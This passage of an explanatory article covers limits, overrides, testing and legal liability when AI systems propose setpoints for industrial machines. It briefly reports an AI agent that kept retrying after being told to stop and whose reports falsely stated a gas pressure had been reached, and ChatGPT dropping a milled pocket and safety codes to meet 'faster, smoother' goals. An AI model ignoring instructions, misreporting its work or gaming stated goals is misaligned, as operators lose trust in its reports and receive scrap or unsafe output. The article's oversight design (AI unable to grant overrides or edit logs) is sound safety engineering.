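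The surveys are more useful on why people defeat safeguards. In 2006, 43% of the reasons respondents gave were about saving time or producing more. In the newer survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting among the tasks for which workers most often defeat safeguards, 52.1% named setting up, and 51.1% named repairs. Workers need to watch the machine move during all three tasks. Movable guards were frequently or permanently defeated according to 45.4% of respondents, but only 14.9% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

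Half of the respondents said that a superior had been aware of a defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated the practice, the estimated share of affected machines was 33%, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and 36.8% of respondents reported an accident, compared with 17.9%. The same people reported both the tolerance and the accidents, so this doesn't prove that one causes the other. Still, a password policy seems unlikely to work in a company whose managers want the limit turned off.

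Bypassing a safeguard can be fatal. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* describes the death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, in 1981. Unhooking the safety fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada climbed over it, accidentally activated the robot, and was crushed. His colleagues didn't know how to stop the robot. According to DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021), experts estimate that defeated safeguards cause a little over a quarter of machine accidents. It also says that most people who work at machines with defeated safeguards know about them, but few feel at greater risk.

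None of these surveys covered checks on AI outputs. Software limits may be easier to defeat unnoticed than physical guards, since an inspector can see a missing guard but not a changed setting. Apfeld and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents visible cases.

Sometimes the manufacturer recommends leaving a limit off. In the forum thread *It was all working beautifully.. then*, the owner of a hobby milling machine from Carbide 3D reports that its carriage keeps hitting the side rail. Another user links to an announcement in which the company, citing many support calls, tells customers, "Do not enable soft limits." A post in *Hard & soft limits to keep Shapeoko from crashing* explains that false alarms from these limits are hard to troubleshoot. The company apparently wanted to avoid nuisance stops and the cost of dealing with them.

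The advice applied to people who used the company's own control program, and another poster says that users of other programs could turn the limits on. The thread dates from the move between two old versions of Grbl, so the advice may have changed. The owner had entered low values for the machine's travel and could not understand why they didn't restrict the carriage. The software limit was off, which shows that a sensible value can appear in the settings without being enforced.

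### When an override is needed

Some overrides are necessary because the limit is wrong for the job. LightBurn's *Troubleshooting*, a help page for laser-engraving software, gives an example. To engrave a cup, the user fits a rotary attachment, which turns the cup with the motor that normally moves the laser along the Y axis. A long Y move now only turns the cup further, so the laser can't hit the end of the axis. Grbl, the machine's control firmware, still raises an alarm if the move is longer than the axis.

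For rotary jobs, LightBurn tells users to disable the software limits temporarily and turn them back on before they return to flat work. This works, but it turns off the limits on every axis when only Y is a problem, and they stay off until somebody remembers to turn them back on. Raising only the Y travel value for the rotary job would keep the check on the other axes.

An override may also be needed for safety. The newborn unit's soft limits had to allow unusually high doses for some babies, and a limit on how fast an oven's temperature can change can block the rapid cooling that would save a batch. If a hard limit has no authorised exception in such cases, people must either accept the harm or bypass the whole system.

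If people need an exception regularly, a special operating mode is better than an override. For troubleshooting, the machine could run at low speed with the guard open, but only while the operator holds down a button. DGUV notes that workers have a reason to defeat safeguards when the manufacturer provides no suitable mode. An equivalent for AI outputs would be a "rotary" or "thick part" setting with its own limits, tested in advance.

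### Who may override, and for how long

An override should replace the limit with another limit, not remove it. Suppose the oven has to cure a new coating that withstands 260 °C and needs a setpoint of 234 °C. The usual hard limit of 230 °C will block it. The company could assign authority like this:

| Who | What they may allow | How long it lasts | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Nothing | Not applicable | Not applicable |
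| Operator | A setpoint above 220 and up to 230 °C | One batch | No |
| Process engineer | A hard limit of up to 235 °C | One named batch | Yes |
| Safety engineer | A change to the 250 °C cut-out | Until the next approved change | Yes, and a test before restarting |

The 235 °C ceiling comes from the earlier margins. The oven can get up to 10 °C hotter than its setpoint, so with a setpoint of 235 °C it could reach 245 °C, 5 °C below the cut-out. With a setpoint of 240 °C, ordinary overshoot could trigger a shutdown.

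The AI system may request an override but must not be able to grant one. This is easy to get wrong if an AI agent runs under an engineer's account, because the agent then has the engineer's permissions. The agent needs its own account, and the approval screen should require something the agent cannot supply, such as a key or a card at the machine.

The override should expire automatically when the batch it was approved for ends, and no other batch should be able to start under it. If it expired at a fixed time instead, that time might come halfway through curing, and the software might lower the setpoint and spoil the batch. Similarly, one approval in the trapped-ion laboratory can cover a set number of uses. An override also needs a latest start time, so that Monday's approval does not apply to a batch postponed until Friday.

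As with confirmations, a second person adds protection only by doing a separate check. The software can ask the second person to look up the coating's maximum temperature and enter it without seeing the first engineer's figure. If the two figures differ, such as 260 and 206, the software blocks the override. A second AI model should not do this check, since it may repeat the first model's mistake.

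The log should record who approved the override, the old and new limits, the reason, the batch, and the time the normal limit was restored. If that time is missing, someone may have forgotten to restore the limit. The AI system should not be able to edit the log. The machine's screen should also show the override while it is active, because the operator on the next shift may not have read the log.

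### Changing the limit itself

A permanent change to a limit needs stricter control than an override because it affects every later batch. The person who proposes a new limit should state the evidence for it, and somebody else should check the margins and test the change before it takes effect. The software can then store the new list of limits under a new version number and keep the old one in case engineers need to restore it.

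Engineers also need to confirm that the machine is using the approved list. At each start, software can compare the active limits with the approved version, including whether each one is switched on, and block operation if they differ. This would catch a setting that a visiting technician changed and forgot to restore. That risk is realistic, since 21.3% of respondents in the newer German survey had seen a manufacturer's own staff defeat safeguards during commissioning or servicing. The approved copy has to be stored where neither the technician's tools nor the AI system can overwrite it, or one mistaken command could change both versions.

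Frequent overrides for one coating are a reason to give that coating its own tested limit, as are repeated confirmations of a warning. If the approved overrides cover different products and nobody has recorded a reason, people have probably started to treat the override as part of the normal start-up.

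## Testing the checks and finding what they miss

Comparing the active limits with the approved list shows whether the machine holds the right numbers, but not whether the software responds correctly when an output breaks a limit. To test that, engineers have to send the software bad outputs on purpose.

Software that passes every such test still covers only the errors that somebody wrote a limit for. In three studies, an AI system spoiled a product, or failed to detect that it was being spoiled, in a way that numerical limits would not catch.

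### Sending bad outputs on purpose

The tester writes down the correct result before each test and sends the output. The tester then reads the setpoint from the controller, because the message on the screen can be right even when the wrong value reaches the machine.

The example oven accepts setpoints from 205 to 220 °C, warns up to 230 °C, lowers anything up to 232 °C to 230 °C, and refuses the rest. These rules give the following tests:

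| Proposed setpoint | Setpoint in the controller | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 219.9 and 220.0 °C | As proposed | None |
| 220.1, 229.9 and 230.0 °C | As proposed | Warning |
| 230.1, 231.9 and 232.0 °C | 230.0 °C | Report of both values |
| 232.1 °C | Previous setpoint | Refusal with a reason |

The tests exactly at a limit catch the common mistake of writing "below 230" instead of "at or below 230". The tester should also send 204.9 °C, because the oven's rules start at 205 °C and perhaps nobody decided how the system should respond to anything lower.

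Other tests imitate faults in the data, the connection or the run:

| Fault | Test on the oven | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | Send 410 °F, then 410 without a unit | Convert the first to 210 °C or refuse it; refuse the second |
| Missing data | Leave out the curing time | Refuse the whole output |
| Missing limits | Start the software without its list of limits | Refuse every output |
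| Stale data | Freeze the temperature reading while the oven heats | Treat the reading as missing once it is too old |
| Lost connection | Unplug the network after sending the temperature but before the time | Keep the old temperature and time |
| Dangerous combination | Send 218 °C for 20 minutes, which overcooks the paint | Refuse both values |
| Refusal in mid-run | Send 240 °C halfway through a batch | Follow the written procedure for a refusal |

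Some unit errors produce a plausible number. Suppose a drying step needs 215 °F, which is about 102 °C. If the value arrives without its unit, the software reads it as 215 °C, which is well inside the normal range. No temperature limit can catch this, so the software has to refuse any value without a unit.

A connection can also fail after the machine has received a command but before its reply gets back, so the sender can't tell whether the command ran. If it did, resending "set 215 °C" does no harm, but resending "raise by 5 °C" raises the setpoint by 10 °C in total. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, the study of an AI agent that writes recipes for a coating machine, the software never resends a command that changes something after the connection is lost, and the agent has to read the machine's state first. The tester should therefore cut the connection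 between the command's arrival and the reply.

Mid-run tests should measure how long the machine takes to become safe. On the coating machine, the abort command returned long before the roughly 30-second shutdown finished. An open message box could hold up the shutdown until someone closed it. When a fault only paused a run, the machine did not close any valves or stop any gas, because nobody had defined what state it should hold while paused. These tests are worth repeating with nobody at the screen.

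Most tests can run on an emulator, a program that imitates the machine, but the final tests need the real equipment. The coating machine's emulator opened a valve fully in a situation where the real valve stayed nearly closed. The emulator also used the machine's configuration file, in which someone had swapped the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves. A recipe that opened the wrong valve therefore looked correct in the emulator. A researcher found the mistake before the agent used the real machine.

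Sending 235 °C to an empty oven is a safe way to test a refusal on real equipment. If the refusal fails, there is nothing inside to spoil, and the separate cut-out still works. Engineers should keep all the tests and repeat them after any change to the limits, the software or the AI model.

### How many clean tests are enough

Sending 230.1 °C a thousand times proves little more than sending it once, because the same code will give the same answer. Repeated tests are useful for measuring how often the software blocks good outputs or misses bad ones across the variety of real work.

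Suppose the software wrongly blocks a share *p* of good outputs. The chance that it approves all of *n* independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that a clean result leaves plausible, engineers can set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If *n* tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The gate in the trapped-ion laboratory approved all 631 legitimate scripts, so its true rate of wrongly rejecting them could still be as high as about 0.5%. In a factory that runs 20 programs a day, that rate would cause a nuisance stop about every ten days. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

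A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. With one wrongful block in 631 scripts, the bound would have been about 0.75%. Engineers who fix the fault can't delete that failure from the count and claim 3/n. They need new tests, because they used the old ones to correct the software.

The rule holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real work. If an engineer makes 600 test programs by slightly changing 20 originals, they may provide little more evidence than 20 tests, and the bound is then about 14%. A new AI model may also write programs in a different style, so clean results with the old model may no longer apply.

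Engineers need to count missed errors separately, because approving 3,000 good outputs doesn't show how many bad ones the software would let through. A factory may have only 30 real examples of bad outputs. If the software catches all 30, it could still miss up to about 10% of similar ones. Engineers can create more examples by altering good outputs, but those will contain only mistakes that someone thought of.

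### What to watch in production

Once the system is running, the log records how it handles real outputs, and a fall in a logged number can be as important as a rise.

| Measure | What a rise can mean | What a fall can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | A new product, a faulty sensor or a changed AI model | Better outputs, or a check that has stopped running |
| Clamps | The AI system aims too close to the limit | Better outputs, or commands that bypass the filter |
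| Average size of a clamp | Wrong units or bad input data | Large errors have stopped, or the software now refuses them |
| Overrides | The limit doesn't suit the work, or overriding has become routine | A better limit, or another way around it |
| Time near a limit | Worn equipment, or an AI system that gains speed by running hot | An easier job, or a sensor that now reads low |
| Repeated requests | The AI system doesn't receive refusals or doesn't act on them | Clearer refusals, or missing log entries |

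Engineers should compare rates, such as refusals per 1,000 outputs, because a busy week produces more outputs and therefore more refusals. Small counts also vary by chance. If the software for an oven averages four refusals a week and they occur independently, a week with eight or more will happen about one week in twenty. A week with none will happen about once a year, so two in a row would be a good reason to check that the software can still refuse outputs.

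The software can also test the validation code directly by sending it a planted setpoint of 2,050 °C each morning, before the first batch, and confirming that the refusal appears in the log. The planted value needs a label so that it doesn't distort the counts.

Repeated requests can show that an AI system is not following its instructions. When the coating machine rejected three uploads because it was set to local control, the agent kept checking whether the setting had changed, even though its instructions were to stop. The repeated checks did no damage, but the same behavior could fill a live control system with useless requests.

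All these numbers can stay normal while the product gets worse, because they mostly count outputs that come near a limit.

### A valid recipe that made the wrong mirror

The coating machine makes X-ray mirrors from alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon. In a process called *sputtering*, a plasma knocks atoms off a piece of ruthenium or carbon, and the atoms settle on a glass plate until a shutter closes. Each mirror has 30 pairs of layers, and each pair should be 6.85 nanometres thick.

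The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude models, received this target along with deposition rates from the laboratory's records. It worked out how long to deposit each layer:

carbon: 5.377 nm ÷ 0.0403 nm per second ≈ 133.4 seconds

ruthenium: 1.473 nm ÷ 0.0471 nm per second ≈ 31.3 seconds

The validation software found no errors in the recipe, and the machine completed every step without an alarm. The two mirrors it made had layer pairs 8.25 and 8.19 nm thick, about 20% too thick. The carbon layers were about 30% too thick and the ruthenium layers about 20% too thin.

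A tighter limit on deposition time would not have helped. A few months earlier, people in the same laboratory had made good mirrors using times of 133 and 31 seconds, so any limit based on past production would have allowed the agent's times. The recorded deposition rates no longer matched the machine's actual rates. The researchers didn't run a human-written recipe on the new control software, so they can't rule out that the software change contributed.

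Making a second mirror didn't reveal the error either, because the two agreed to within 0.8%. The researchers found it by measuring how the mirrors reflected X-rays at different angles, which gives the thickness directly. The agent then used the measurements to shorten the carbon time to 103.6 seconds and lengthen the ruthenium time to 37.3 seconds. The next mirror was 2.3% off target, within the 3% limit the researchers had set before the experiment. After another correction, the error was 0.8%.

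The ruthenium deposition rate was also wrong outside the range where people had measured it. The rate came from layers about 1.5 nm thick, but the agent used it for a much thicker layer that helps the mirror stick to the glass. That layer came out about 13 nm thick instead of the intended 19.7 nm. The agent kept the same deposition time for the corrected mirrors, even though measurements had already pointed to the shortfall.

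Another time, the operator forgot to load the glass. The machine has no sensor for it, so the recipe ran on an empty holder and ended normally. A thickness check that day revealed the mistake.

The third failure involved command formats, which differ between the machine's devices. The machine accepted one wrongly formatted command, discarded it and logged nothing, so the sender could believe that a power supply was on when it was still off. Measuring a finished mirror might expose such a fault, but only after the run had wasted hours of machine time.

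The researchers have a financial interest in this equipment. Oleksiy Penkov, the lead author, founded and owns the company that sells the control software and the laboratory's electronic notebook. One co-author owns shares in that company, and another is a director of the company that built the machine. They disclose this and list 16 defects, most of them in the software company's own products, which makes their account of the failures more believable. Their statement that none of the defects belongs to the agent is less informative, because they list the agent's poor decisions separately.

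### A sensor that drifted

In a simulated sawmill at RISE, a Swedish research institute, AI agents monitored a timber-drying kiln. They could diagnose faults and request actions within fixed limits. Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, reports that when a moisture sensor gradually began to give wrong readings, none of the tested models identified the fault. The simulated wood was damaged, and no alarm went off.

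A drifting sensor is hard to spot because the controller can hide the error. Suppose the kiln should dry wood until its water weighs 12% as much as the dry wood, but the sensor reads 4 percentage points too high. The kiln keeps drying until the screen shows 12%, when the true figure is 8%, and wood that dry may crack. The final reading looks normal, so the only signs of trouble are elsewhere, such as a longer drying time or a higher energy bill.

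A limit on the rate of change won't catch the drift either. If the error builds up over two months, it grows by less than 0.1 points a day, which is far less than the moisture changes in a normal hour of drying.

Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, says that how well an agent performs depends on the data its tools give it. RISE is working on ways to attach more information to sensor data, such as the unit, the sensor's position and the values that make sense for the process. For example, 50 °C may be normal in a timber kiln but a sign of a serious fault in a cooling system. This would help an agent recognise a wrong unit or a mislabelled sensor. It would not be enough to expose the drift in the kiln example, because 12% is a sensible value.

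The magazine doesn't name the models or report how many runs they had, how fast the sensor drifted, or whether human operators would have done better. The test shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often. The test is part of a project that runs until April 2029, according to *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*, an entry from Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that funds the project.

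### A faster program without the pocket

*CNC Milling Optimization via Intelligent Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment at the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca in Romania. The researchers gave ChatGPT a working program for an aluminium car part and asked for better quality and a shorter machining time. They didn't tell it to keep every feature of the part.

ChatGPT returned a program that no longer milled the pocket, a recess in the part. ChatGPT had also removed G28, which sends the machine back to a safe position, and G43, which makes the controller allow for the length of the tool. Without G43, a tool that sticks out 80 mm could end up 80 mm too low. The researchers put G43 back by hand before running the program, because otherwise the tool would have broken. They then machined three parts, and none matched the drawing.

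The time saving is smaller than the paper reports. Its machining times of 2.39 and 1.45 minutes are actually 2 minutes 39 seconds and 1 minute 45 seconds, so the new program saved 54 of 159 seconds, or 34%, not 37%. Skipping the pocket saved 45 of those seconds. The remaining operations went from 114 to 105 seconds, a real saving of about 8%.

The paper also reports that spindle speeds rose by 8 to 17%, but the speeds it lists rose from 6,000 revolutions per minute to between 6,500 and 7,500, which is an increase of 8 to 25%. Anyone who used the stated percentage to estimate tool wear would start from the wrong speed.

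Average surface roughness fell from 0.68 to 0.11 micrometres, but the drawing allowed up to 3.2, so the original parts were already smooth enough. Although the new program did better on both measures the researchers had asked ChatGPT to improve, the part it produced was scrap.

The researchers suggest that ChatGPT removed the pocket because language models tend to give short answers, and the pocket took up 31% of the program. One request about one program can't establish that, and ChatGPT may have had no reason to treat the pocket as essential. The experiment used a version from late 2024 or early 2025, and newer models may well keep the pocket. A factory still has to check that it is there, because the shortened program contains no number that would break a limit.

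### Checks that use other information

Catching these failures takes information that the limits don't use. Some of it comes from the finished product, and some is available before the machine starts.

Someone should measure the product with an instrument that neither the AI system nor the controller relies on. The best time is right after the machine makes its first part with a new recipe, material or AI model, before it makes the rest. After that, the longer the factory waits between measurements, the more it can lose. If a machine makes 30 parts an hour and someone measures one every two hours, up to 60 bad parts can accumulate before anyone notices.

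The measuring instrument needs checking too. In the mirror research, a quick gauge for total thickness read 8 to 9% lower than the X-ray measurement on a later mirror. Such a gauge can reveal a missing glass plate but can't confirm that the thickness is within a 3% tolerance.

The AI system should not be able to choose or edit the results. In the mirror experiment, a person entered every measurement used to judge the agent, and the agent could write only to its own project. This precaution was sensible because the agent's reports contained errors, including a false statement that the gas had reached a certain pressure.

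The software that checks for a running spindle at each cutting move can also check that length compensation is on for the tool in use. Searching the file for "G43" is not enough, because the command might come after the first cut or apply to the previous tool.

To catch a missing feature, the software needs a reference for what the part should look like. If the AI system has revised an existing program, the software can compare the operations in both versions and refuse the new one if any are missing. For a new program, it can simulate the cutting and compare the result with the design. If the program leaves out a pocket measuring 40 by 20 by 5 mm, the simulated part will have 4,000 cubic millimetres too much metal. A collision check would miss this error because the tool can't hit anything in a pocket it never enters.

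**Sensor cross-checks.** Two moisture sensors of the same type may drift in the same direction, so it is better to compare a sensor with a different kind of measurement, such as the weight of the wood in the kiln. A stack containing 1,000 kg of dry wood should weigh 1,120 kg at 12% moisture. If the sensor reads 12% but the stack weighs 1,080 kg, either the wood is at 8% or the scale is wrong, and someone has to check before the kiln continues. The calculation requires the dry weight, which workers can estimate by drying a few samples completely.

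After sending a command, the software should read the machine's state to confirm that the command took effect. This would expose the discarded power supply command, but only if the reading is up to date. In the first run on the coating machine, neither power supply delivered any voltage, and the agent couldn't tell because its readings were out of date. A researcher saw no plasma and ordered the agent to stop. Every reading therefore needs a timestamp, and the software should check a physical effect, such as the current, as well as whether the supply is switched on.

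A check that relies on a single reading can also pass when it shouldn't. The coating machine's recipe waits for the gas to reach a set pressure, but continues after the first reading above it. A brief surge when the gas started flowing ended the wait, although the pressure never settled at the required level. Requiring the reading to stay in range for several seconds would prevent this.

Some conditions need checking before the run, such as whether the workpiece is in place and clamped. Hashem Pour, Mahjourian and Nguyen (2025), in *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining*, tested whether an AI model could do this from a screenshot of the control panel. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the screenshot and a lathe program, and asked whether the two were compatible. If the program started the spindle, the light showing that the clamp had closed had to be on. If it commanded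 a move along an axis, the light showing that the machine had established its position on that axis had to be on.

When the model saw the whole screen and had no worked examples, it judged compatibility correctly in 11 of 16 test cases. With seven examples, it got 12 right. The examples made it worse at reading the clamp light. Its correct readings fell from 11 to 5, or to 8 when it also received an enlarged view of the lights. Always answering "clamped" would have been correct in 9 cases.

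Hashem Pour and colleagues designed the system for students learning to write programs, and a wrong answer may only confuse them. On a production machine, an undetected open clamp could let the workpiece fly out of the lathe. Comparing the program with the machine's state is still a good idea, but ordinary code can do it more reliably by reading the clamp signal from the controller. If an older machine doesn't provide that signal, an electrician can usually add a switch that prevents the spindle from starting while the clamp is open.

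## Who answers for the result

Suppose a worker swaps the 200 mm grinding wheel from the earlier example for a 400 mm one, also rated for a rim speed of 50 metres per second. The larger wheel can only stand about 2,390 rpm, but nobody changes the software speed limit of 4,770 rpm or the overspeed protection setting. An AI system whose data still lists the smaller wheel then proposes 5,000 rpm.

The wheel can shatter and injure someone whether the software warns about this proposal, clamps it or refuses it. Which of these the software does affects who is suspected of being at fault and sometimes who pays.

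### One shattered wheel, three responses

With an advisory warning, the screen shows "5,000 rpm proposed, maximum 4,770". The operator confirms, and the wheel bursts with its rim moving at about 105 metres per second. The log records the operator's name next to the confirmed speed, so the investigation will probably start there. But an operator who had rejected the proposal and entered 4,700 rpm, below the displayed maximum, would also have burst the wheel.

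With a clamp, the filter lowers the speed to 4,770 rpm, the limit for a wheel that is no longer on the machine, and the wheel now fitted bursts at about 100 metres per second. The AI system never proposed that speed and no operator chose it. Whoever wrote the rule and whoever entered the limit both helped determine the command. The AI supplier can correctly say that its output never ran, as can the filter's supplier that the filter made the speed lower, but neither fact explains why the limit was out of date.

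With a refusal, the software blocks 5,000 rpm and reports that the maximum is 4,770. The AI system tries again with 4,700, the software accepts it, and the wheel bursts. Nobody confirmed the speed and no rule changed it, so attention turns to the people who maintain the limits.

If the limit had been correct, the refusal would have prevented the accident. Whoever set the limit would then answer for different losses, such as lost production from a needlessly strict limit or an injury from a badly planned stop. For example, many grinding machines hold the workpiece with an electromagnet. If a refusal mid-run cuts all the power while the wheel is still slowing down, the magnet releases the part and the wheel can throw it across the room.

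### Causing harm, doing a job badly and owing compensation

Investigators, managers and courts all ask who was responsible, but they mean different things by it.

*Causal responsibility* belongs to anyone whose act or omission affected the result. That includes the worker who changed the wheel, whoever should have updated the limit, and the company that supplied the AI system. A person can be causally responsible without being at fault. The worker, for example, may have done everything correctly if the written procedure for changing a wheel never mentioned the software.

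*Professional responsibility* depends on what a person's role required. The operator who confirmed 5,000 rpm when the display showed a maximum of 4,770 did the job badly, even though staying within that limit would not have saved the wheel. The engineer in charge of the limits probably did worse, because keeping them matched to the machine was the engineer's whole task.

*Legal responsibility* is what a court or regulator can enforce, and it often falls on a company instead of a person. Many legal systems make employers pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work. A manufacturer can also owe compensation for a defective product even if nobody on its staff was careless.

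Mixing these up leads to bad decisions after an accident. Disciplining the operator addresses one professional failing, but the 4,770 is still in the software.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame despite having had little control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because taking the blame protects the system's reputation.

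One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still went to the operators who had relied on the panel.

A confirmation button can create the same situation. The designer chooses the limit, the wording and the number of warnings per shift, while the operator only clicks. People are known to override most warnings of this kind, so a designer who relies on the click can predict that it will fail and that the operator will be blamed.

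Some operators deserve blame, though, and the idea of a crumple zone can excuse them too easily. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing factor. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, after prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. The case can be used to support Elish's idea, because the driver was prosecuted and the company was not, or to criticize it, because the driver was streaming a show when she should have been watching the road.

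The operator's share of the blame depends on what they could have known, how much time they had, and whether they could realistically have rejected the output. If the screen had shown 2,390 rpm and the operator had confirmed 5,000 anyway, it would be fair to give them much of the blame. But the screen actually showed a maximum twice as high as the safe one, so most of the blame belongs elsewhere.

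### What EU law requires of the machine

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027. Its main duties fall on the manufacturer, which includes a company that builds a machine for its own use. A factory can also take on a manufacturer's duties by making a *substantial modification*. This is a physical or digital change that the original manufacturer did not plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. Connecting an AI system that proposes speeds within the range of the existing overspeed protection may not be a substantial modification. It probably is one if the connection creates a new hazard that requires an extra guard and changes to the safety control system.

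Several of the regulation's requirements for control systems apply directly to the grinder. Neither errors in the control logic nor reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation may lead to hazardous situations. Confirming a warning without reading it is a highly foreseeable error, so a manufacturer will struggle to defend a design that depends on the operator reading it. Designers must also take particular care to prevent the machine from ejecting moving parts or a piece it is holding, which includes the part on the magnet.

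The manufacturer has to establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. An AI system that could raise its own overspeed limit would therefore break this rule. However, the rule does not correct a limit that becomes wrong when the wheel is changed. The manufacturer has to foresee the wheel change and provide for it, for example by requiring the operator to enter the wheel's size before the machine will start.

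There are further rules for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy:

- The system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- If software performs a safety function, the system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and that data has to be kept for one year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

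A limit on movement space keeps a robot arm inside its fence, but it doesn't prevent a correctly positioned grinding wheel from running at the wrong speed. The task definition should therefore include permitted speeds for each wheel.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A model that keeps adjusting itself to production data seems to fit. A language model that does not change after installation is a harder case, because its answers still vary. A manufacturer that is unsure can follow the stricter rules, since a defined task and a log are useful for either kind of model.

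### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

The EU's AI Act sets additional requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which were due to apply directly to some AI in machinery. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a list of products exempt from most of the Act's direct requirements. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A company that sells a grinder in 2027 therefore has to meet the Machinery Regulation without those additions, but can expect them to take effect during the machine's life.

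Whether an AI system is high-risk depends partly on whether it is a *safety component*, a term the Omnibus narrowed. According to its introductory text, a system does not perform a safety function if its only purpose is something like performance optimisation, automation or user assistance. An AI system that proposes grinding speeds seems to fit that description.

However, the European Union's definition also covers a component whose failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". A wrong speed can burst a wheel, so the system may qualify even if it is called an optimiser. The best argument for excluding it is that if an independent safety function reliably stops the wheel at its rated speed, a bad proposal wastes time but endangers nobody. That argument fails for the grinder in the example because its protection had the wrong setting.

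Under the Act, a factory that uses AI outside the high-risk category must still take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, taking into account what they already know and how they use the system. The Omnibus makes clear that the factory does not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. For the operator of the grinder, sensible training would cover where the displayed maximum comes from and when it might be wrong.

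### Claiming compensation in the EU

An injured person can claim compensation under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), if the product was placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Summaries written before a May 2026 correction may give a date that is one day off. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products, so a grinder sold in 2020 and AI software first sold in 2027 can fall under different rules in the same accident.

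Software now counts as a product, wherever it runs. So does a *digital manufacturing file*, which contains the information a machine needs to make an object automatically, such as a milling program that an AI company sells to a factory. A single proposed speed is harder to classify, because the directive's introductory text excludes mere information, but the software that produced the speed is still a product. Free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, so a volunteer who contributes to Grbl is not liable under the directive, but a company that sells a machine with Grbl inside can be.

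The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product and how any ability to keep learning after its sale affects it. For a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, such as a safety filter, they also consider whether it failed to do so.

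Genorma's *Reinforced role of European standards*, a commentary on the directive, explains that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Terms in a supplier's contract, such as "the operator must verify every output", do not limit its liability to an injured person either.

A court may still reduce the compensation the manufacturer owes if the fragment hits the operator who clicked to confirm 5,000 rpm, because of the operator's own fault. If it hits a colleague at the next machine, the operator is a third party, and the click does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the colleague.

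The directive also leaves a large gap for factories. People can claim compensation under it for death, injury and damage to private property, but not for damage to property used only for work. If the wheel wrecks the grinder and a week's production without hurting anyone, the factory has to rely on its contracts, insurance or other national law.

Proving a defect in an AI system can be very difficult for someone outside the company. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

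A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, but will need its own evidence to do so.

### Design and warnings in US law

US product liability is mostly state law. The American Law Institute summarises it in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which binds a state's courts only if that state has adopted it. Section 2 describes defects in manufacturing, in design, and in instructions or warnings. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe.

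Under comment *l* to that section, a seller should generally adopt a safer design when it can reasonably remove a risk, and a warning that leaves much of the risk in place is not a substitute.

The Texas Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic was mounting a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded and injured him. A label on the tyre warned against this and included a picture of a worker thrown into the air. The mechanic argued that a different bead (the edge that grips the rim), which competitors already used, would have prevented the explosion. The court upheld the jury's finding that the design was defective despite the warning.

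A worker injured by the grinding wheel could make a similar argument. Software that asks for the wheel size and refuses any speed above the wheel's rating is a plausible alternative to an on-screen message, and it probably costs little. The manufacturer could reply that refusals can also be dangerous, as with the part that comes off the magnet, and a court would have to weigh those dangers. The worker's argument is easier to make when the software comes as part of a machine, because US courts have not settled when software alone is a product.

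An injured worker would probably sue the manufacturer, because workers' compensation usually covers injuries on the job and generally prevents employees from suing their employer for negligence. The employer answers to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA has no regulations specific to AI in safety programmes, according to National Law Review, but existing duties still apply, and an employer cannot pass them on to a vendor or an algorithm. These duties include keeping the workplace free of recognised serious hazards and following the rules on machine guards and on isolating energy during maintenance. AI can supplement a required physical guard but not replace it.

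OSHA's rule on abrasive wheels applies even more directly to the accident. Before mounting a wheel, the user has to check that the machine's spindle speed does not exceed the maximum marked on the wheel. This works well for a machine with one speed, but if an AI system can change the speed later, the check has to cover the highest speed it could command. Here, that means comparing the 4,770 rpm in the software with the maximum marked on the new wheel.

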